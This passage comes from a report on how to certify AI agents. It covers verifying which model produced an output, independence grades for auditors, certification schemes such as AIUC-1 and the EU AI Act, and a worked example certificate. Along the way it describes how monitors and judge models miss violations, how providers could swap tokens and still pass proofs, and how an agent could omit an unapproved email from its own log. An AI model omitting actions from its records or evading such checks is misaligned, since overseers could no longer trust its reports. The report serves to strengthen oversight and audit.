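Their method applies to servers that sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the highest total. With the same seed, the checker gets the same random numbers. If $\hat t$ is the token the checker would pick and $t^*$ is the recorded one, the score for that position is

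$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit, $g$ the random number and $T$ the temperature. The score is zero when the tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time. Suppose that at temperature 1 "unsafe" has a total of 3.4 and "safe" has 3.3. A recorded "safe" then has a score of 0.1, which rounding could explain. A score of 2 would suggest that the recorded model did not choose that word.

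Averaged over 300 tokens, the scores distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, more than many judges write for one verdict, so a checker would have to combine several replies. An average could also hide a change to the one word that may decide a verdict, so the checker should look at that word's score separately. If "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly tied, the checker can't tell which one the judge returned.

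Both methods are open source and add little or no work for the server. But they require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot check a closed model this way.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm a calculation without repeating it. Until recently, producing such a proof was far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cited a 2025 estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take weeks.

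*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving a run of 16,384 tokens, enough for a 10,000-word trajectory and a verdict, takes 398 seconds. At the same hourly price, that costs about 28 cents, so 1,000 trajectories would take 110 hours of GPU time and cost about $275.

The proof covers a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. On ordinary text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86% of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models had accuracy within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that an early conversion of a small model produced nonsense, and notes that a proof about the converted model cannot certify that it behaves like the original. An assessor who uses the whole-number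 version as the judge from the start, and measures its sensitivity and specificity directly, does not need it to match the original.

Sable is meant for open models, because repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has proved runs of a model with 400 billion parameters. The measurements of FlashProve cover texts of 1,024 tokens, and most trajectories are longer than that.

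Proofs for closed models exactly as providers serve them are at an earlier stage. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and would still not protect a verdict that depends on one token.

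| Method | What it shows | What the checker needs or must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, witnessed log | Nobody changed the record after signing | An honest signer and witness | Established for web security, experimental for agents |
| Attested execution | Specific hardware ran this model on this input | The hardware manufacturer | Prototype with a small model |
| Activation fingerprint | The model's activations fit the text | The weights | Open-source software |
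| Token check with a shared seed | The model would have chosen these tokens | The weights, seed and sampling method | Open-source software |
| Cryptographic proof | A whole-number model produced exactly this reply | The mathematics and the proof software | Research software for open models |

### Independence grades

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that audit reports grade three kinds of independence from 0 to 3.

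| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most the same cloud | Signed records with an outside witness |
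| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component | Records from attested execution or a proof of the computation |

The middle column covers the problem of effective votes, because an auditor that uses the same model as the agent tends to miss the same faults. A company that does not disclose which models it uses cannot receive a grade above 1 in this column.

The evidence grade depends on who could have falsified the records without detection. At grade 1, the provider can still rewrite its logs. At grade 2, it can't rewrite them after signing, but it could have invented them beforehand. Grade 3 also rules out invention, if the hardware or proof system is sound. An audit's evidence gets the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on. If an assessor runs the judge in protected hardware but takes the trajectories from the developer's ordinary logs, the evidence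 still gets grade 1, because the developer could have removed a harmful action before the judge received them.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander argue, someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. But the levels aren't calibrated against each other, and in the paper's model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch from 0% to 52% of the hardest type of fault. Those percentages are based on assumed values, not measurements, so the three separate grades are more informative than either the overall grade or the percentages.

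The evidence grade covers whether someone could have altered a record (*integrity*), but not how much of the relevant activity the record includes (*coverage*). Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that fingerprinted 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the download had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A hash of such a file is correct, and an assessor could sign it and have it witnessed, but it covers only the beginning of the page. Similarly, in Xia and colleagues' blank agent steps, every text matched its hash although the tool calls were missing.

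Each important record should therefore also state whether the observation finished, which larger set it came from, and what the assessor left out and why. In the example record, the completeness entry covers part of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let a record without this information support conclusions only about the observed part.

A record can have the highest evidence grade and full coverage and still contain a wrong verdict. In Weng and colleagues' study, a judge repeatedly labelled an agent "unsafe" for refusing an illegal request. Protected hardware would have attested that the judge produced this label, and a cryptographic proof would have confirmed every token of its output. A complete record at least lets outsiders read what the judge read and decide whether they agree with the verdict.

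## What certification schemes require and what a certificate could state

The certification scheme determines whether an assessor has to keep such records or show that the judge is reliable. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI, and certification under the EU AI Act covers a system's compliance with the law.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It comes closest to the certificate in the running example because it applies to identified agents and includes tests of what they do. AIUC described the certification process in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Accredited outside auditors assess the applicant's controls, while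 AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that sells customer service agents. The standard requires outside tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, invented facts, unsafe tool calls and other risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent must meet set benchmarks in these tests.

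ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. At three minutes per test, a person would need about 290 hours to grade them, so a language model is an obvious candidate. The requirements and controls in the July 2026 release do not specify whether people, fixed rules or language models grade the results. They set no limit on the grader's error rate and do not require reruns or labelled cases. An assessor could therefore satisfy them with a grader whose sensitivity nobody has measured.

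The standard handles model changes mainly through the company's own procedures. The company has to define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model or the removal of a guardrail, and test those changes internally before deployment. One suggested sign of a material change is a 10% shift in evaluation performance. If a language model does the evaluating, an update to that model could produce such a shift when the agent hasn't changed, or hide a real shift.

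The requirements don't suspend the certificate when the agent's model changes, so the first outside check after a change may be the next quarterly test. Models can change more often than that. DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-chat` about every two months on average.

AIUC asks for more in its proposals to the financial authorities than in its own standard. It proposes that a bank should repeat the affected tests after certain changes, including new model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring controls. It also suggests that each assurance record show a current status, such as "approved", "restricted" or "suspended". AIUC-1 certificate holders do not have to follow these recommendations.

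Two other provisions affect whether outsiders could check a result. AIUC-1 requires logs, but makes tamper-evident logs optional. It also calls for companies to limit public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics, because attackers could use them. An assessor can comply and still identify the tested system by publishing a hash of the configuration and giving auditors the full file in confidence.

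### Conflicts of interest in AIUC-1

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor. It also largely decides what the auditor examines, because the standard does not define "AI agent". Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

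A further conflict appears in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC tests agents that it has helped to prepare, because its staff first look for gaps in the company's controls and help to close them. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice. The certification body BSI has a similarly narrow role, offering an audit of operational controls in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Neither firm describes regrading AIUC's test results.

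AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. The idea has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. The reply is convincing for harms that lead to insurance claims, such as an agent paying out wrong refunds. It is weaker for harms that no policy covers or that nobody traces back to the agent.

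Losses also arrive late, so a lenient test could bring in certification fees for some time before claims exposed the problem. Trout and colleagues, whose corresponding author works at AIUC, warn that AI changes too fast for models based on past losses to stay accurate.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and acknowledges that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC too, because if it graded every certified agent with the same judge model, the types of failure that judge misses would go undetected in all of them.

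An inexpensive improvement would be for the outside auditor to have people grade a random sample of AIUC's stored tests, including tests the agent passed. To address the choice of auditor, Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

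### ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's drafts

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for *management systems*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation handles AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate attests that the organisation has a documented, audited process for finding and treating risks, not that any particular system is safe. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. BSI presents it as a way to ensure that auditors are competent and rigorous.

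*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the evidence behind such a certificate as an audit trail and a statement of which controls apply. The auditor does not certify the number of unsafe verdicts in a test or the accuracy of a judge. Replacing an agent's model does not by itself end the certificate, because the certificate is not about that model.

The EU AI Act concerns individual systems, but its main requirements apply only to high-risk ones. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), under the Act as amended in July 2026, the duties on logging and human oversight begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

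Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most Annex III systems carry out this assessment themselves, so no outside body issues a certificate. A certificate from an outside body can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. A hosted judge model is unlikely to remain available that long, so nobody could rerun it in the certificate's final years.

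The provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An unofficial compliance template, davidcockson-compliance's *Model Change Management Protocol*, applies this definition to prompts and counts a change to the type of output as a substantial modification, but not a documented, minor change of wording.

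Abraham and Bucknall object that legal terms such as "substantial modification" rarely have clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but that threshold mainly applies to further training. A provider could change an agent's behaviour considerably with a new system prompt or safety classifier without using any training compute.

The Act does not mention language model judges, but European standards may set more specific rules. A system that meets an officially published *harmonised* standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists draft standards on risk management, logging, accuracy and robustness, and a supporting draft on evaluation methods for language systems. Requirements on judges would fit naturally in the supporting draft. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised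 standard, so meeting it does not create this presumption.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and nobody can be certified for following it. NIST AI 300-1, a draft from the summer of 2026, provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao notes that the templates therefore define no field for an agent's approval gates and execution rules. NIST AI 200-2, a draft framework from the same summer for evaluating AI systems, cautions that benchmarks often measure proxies.

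NIST is also developing language model judges that check an agent's output against trusted documents and record the supporting evidence. NIST evidently regards such judges as legitimate tools, but the project is not a standard for certifying agents with them. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers neither agent evaluations nor the interpretation of results, the two subjects on which certifiers of agents most need guidance.

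| Scheme | What it covers | Rules on judge models and their errors | When the agent's model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its controls | None in the July 2026 requirements | The company approves and tests the change, and outside tests follow each quarter |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Outside what the certificate attests | The certificate continues |
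| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's compliance | None in the Act itself | New assessment if the change is a substantial modification |
| NIST drafts | Guidance, no certificate | Tools under development | No certificate to suspend |

### Laboratories and human assessors

Critics argue that an instrument cannot support a certificate if it changes without notice and outsiders cannot verify it. The evidence on hosted judges gives them a strong case, since no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's study let outsiders confirm which system was answering.

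Defenders reply that other assessors also vary. Human annotators in Weng and colleagues' study often disagreed about which cases were clear, and two laboratories can get different results from the same sample. Certification manages this variation by having laboratories calibrate their instruments, take proficiency tests and state the uncertainty of their results. Variation alone doesn't rule out certification, since food and drinking water are certified despite it.

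An assessor can calibrate a judge by running it on an anchor set, much as a laboratory weighs a reference mass to find the error of its balance. A balance that reads 0.1 grams too high at both 100 and 200 grams will almost certainly do the same at 150, but a judge's errors do not vary so smoothly. The judges of web agents mentioned earlier, for instance, missed far more successes on long trajectories than on short ones. An anchor set therefore calibrates a judge only for trajectories similar to those in the set.

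The reference values are also less certain. The weight of a reference mass is known within narrow limits, while an anchor's label is the opinion of people who may disagree. Assessors can partly avoid this problem by using violations that nobody disputes, but then they learn little about borderline cases.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares the results. This would be easier with trajectories than with water or blood, because trajectories can be copied exactly for free. However, several assessors may use the same judge model. Suppose five assessors label 200 trajectories, of which 40 are unsafe. Four of them use the same judge and miss the same 8 unsafe trajectories, while the fifth catches all 40. If the organiser treats the majority verdict as correct, the four get perfect scores and the fifth appears to have raised 8 false alarms.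 Organisers of laboratory tests sometimes use the participants' consensus as the reference value, but for judge models they would need independent human labels.

A statement of uncertainty can include the judge's measured error rates, but those rates apply only to the version of the judge that the assessor tested. A laboratory knows when its balance has been repaired and can recalibrate it, whereas an assessor who uses a hosted judge may never learn of an update. The stated uncertainty is therefore trustworthy only up to the last successful anchor test.

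The comparison holds much better for a self-hosted judge. Such a judge even has one advantage, because the assessor can give another laboratory exact copies of both the instrument and the sample, which no chemist can do. The critics' argument therefore rules out only some language model judges, mainly hosted ones that nobody retests.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Where some doubt remains, a certificate could similarly state that its verdicts depend on a provider's word about which model ran, so that readers can give it less weight.

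### Permissions, controls and processes instead of behaviour

Some of these problems disappear if the assessor certifies what the agent can do. Suppose the operating system prevents an agent from writing outside one project folder. An assessor can check the setting, try to make the agent write elsewhere, and confirm that each attempt fails. No judge has to interpret anything, and the result should still hold after a model update as long as the restriction stays in place.

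AIUC-1 includes controls of this kind, such as limits on which tools an agent may call, caps on transactions and, as an option, human approval for sensitive actions. These controls are a good basis for certification because the outcome of each check is a plain fact. But they don't cover harm an agent can do within its permissions. An agent confined to one folder can still delete the wrong files in it, and an agent with permission to email customers can mislead them.

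Controls can also contain language models. If a model screens each tool call and blocks dangerous ones, the certificate again depends on a monitor's error rate. The assessor should therefore list controls that work by fixed rules separately from those that rely on a model's judgement.

Certifying a company's management process avoids judge errors, and the certificate stays valid through most technical changes. This is useful to a customer who wants to know whether the company investigates incidents. But two companies with equally good procedures may run agents with very different violation rates, so a customer choosing between the agents still needs a test of their behaviour.

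The approaches work best together. Fixed limits can cap the worst damage, a test can estimate how often the agent misbehaves within those limits, and a management audit can check that someone responds when the agent misbehaves.

### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

Whatever the subject of the certificate, the wording has to be precise enough to check. Zhao, adapting a method from financial auditing, calls a claim about an agent *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

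- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Zhao starts with a more concrete claim, a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email", and narrows it to one that can be audited. The narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of a policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance. The auditor compares three logs, written separately by the agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway.

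For a claim that every action meets a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the records capture every covered action, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

In the example, the mail gateway recorded one delivery with no approval in the server's complete log. That single email contradicts the claim. The user had clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the policy requires an approval from the server. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The lost log may have contained a person's approval, so the auditor can't call this email a violation, and the verdict is "undecidable".

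Supporting such a claim is much harder than contradicting it. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and omits it from its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported". Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

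An assessor who tests an agent before deployment can meet this condition more easily than an auditor who arrives afterwards, because the assessor runs the test environment and can have each tool keep its own log of the calls it receives. If those logs match the calls in the trajectories, the judge has at least received every action that went through the tools.

The method does not cover rules that need interpretation, such as "discloses no identifying information", because no field in a log shows whether the agent complied. Assessors use language model judges for these rules, but the judges' verdicts can be wrong. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, so a person has to confirm it before it contradicts the claim. If a judge misses a fifth of violations, 982 "safe" verdicts do not establish that all 982 trajectories complied. An assessor who has measured these errors can use the verdicts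 to support a claim about the rate of violations, but not one about every action.

A certificate should give the judge's results separately for each main type of violation and state who labelled the cases. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it can hide large differences in performance. Zhao gives the example of a set of rules that detect excessive permissions in 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on individual sources. On two sources, they did slightly worse than a program that flagged everything. A language model judge supplied the labels for three of the sources, so the scores there partly measure agreement with that judge.

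### Changes that should suspend a certificate

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change". They describe what AI providers should do after an update, and their numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

A *component trigger* requires the provider to log and disclose, within a set time, changes to parts of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, classifiers, tools or routing. A *drift trigger* requires the provider to update its documentation when replies to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. A *capability trigger* requires a full re-evaluation when performance or refusals change beyond a threshold, or when a new dangerous capability appears.

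A certificate can use the same triggers, but it has to specify their consequences. It also has to treat a change in the agent differently from a change in the judge, because only the first alters the certified system. A change in the judge affects only the verdicts the assessor has not yet collected.

| Trigger | If it concerns the agent | If it concerns the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The developer reports the change. The new version has no certificate until the assessor has repeated the affected tests | The assessor runs the anchor set before using the judge again |
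| Drift | The assessor suspends the certificate and looks for an unreported change | The assessor compares verdicts on the anchor set, because changed wording may not matter |
| Capability | The certificate ends, and the agent needs a complete new test | The assessor measures sensitivity and specificity again |

Neither component triggers nor drift tests are enough alone. Triggers depend on someone reporting the change, and even the agent's developer may not know about a silent update. Drift tests can catch silent updates but may miss a new tool that the agent seldom uses.

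A certificate suspended after every small edit would be useless for software that changes weekly. The assessor can avoid this by listing permitted changes in advance, as EU law does with planned modifications. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School judges more changes case by case. New versions, material prompt changes and new retrieval sources may trigger a reassessment, and after a developer fixes a fault, the lab decides whether a limited test is enough. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment when the company can show which parts of the system a change did not affect.

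### A certificate for the 1,000-task example

The table shows "our agent is safe" rewritten as a certificate that an outsider could check. The details are invented, but the figures follow the running example.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the agent breaks the policy in at most 3.5% of runs on tasks of the tested kind |
| Agent | Version 2.4, with its model snapshot, system prompt, tools and permissions, and a hash of the full configuration |
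| Policy | Version 3.1, full text attached |
| Tasks | 1,000 different office tasks drawn at random from a described collection, one run each |
| Records | Trajectories from the assessor's test environment, which matched separate logs kept by the tools |
| Judge | Qwen3-32B on the assessor's own server, with hashes of the weights, prompt and software. Three planned runs per trajectory |
| Judge error | The judge caught 160 of 200 known violations (80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%). An annex gives results by type of violation |
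| Human review | People confirmed 10 of the 18 flagged trajectories and found no violations in a random 235 of the other 982 |
| Decision rule | Fixed before the first run. Supported if the upper limit for the violation rate is below 4%, contradicted if the lower limit is above 4%, otherwise undecidable |
| Interests | The developer paid the assessor, who gives it no advice and sells it no insurance |
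| Validity | Twelve months, with a monthly drift test of the agent |
| Suspension | Any change to the model, tools or permissions, any prompt change outside the permitted list, or unexplained drift |
| Not covered | Other kinds of task, users who try to manipulate the agent, and violations that the human reviewers also missed |

The 3.5% comes mainly from the human review. People confirmed 10 violations and found none in the sample of 235, so the judge is unlikely to have missed more than 13 others. Allowing for the choice of tasks raises the upper limit from 2.3% to about 3.5%. This calculation does not use the judge's sensitivity, but readers need it to assess later tests in which people review fewer trajectories.

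The original certificate claimed that the agent behaves unsafely at most 2% of the time. The same evidence does not settle that claim, because the true rate could be below or above 2%. The evidence does contradict the claim that the agent never breaks the policy, because people confirmed ten violations. The assessor cannot choose the 4% limit after seeing these results, so a developer who needs a 2% certificate has to pay for more tasks and human review.

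A supported claim also does not make the agent acceptable for every use. A violation rate of up to 3.5% might be tolerable for an agent that drafts internal memos but far too high for one that makes payments. AIUC similarly says that banks should decide for themselves whether an agent's remaining risk is acceptable, whatever certificate the agent has.

If the judge were hosted, its entry in the certificate would change most. The assessor could name the snapshot and the dates of the runs, but would have to add that only the provider can confirm which system replied. The certificate should also include the dates of the anchor tests before and after the audit. If the later test showed that the judge had become more lenient, the assessor could not tell when the change happened. The assessor would then have to judge the stored trajectories again with another model, or have people read more of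 them, before issuing the certificate.
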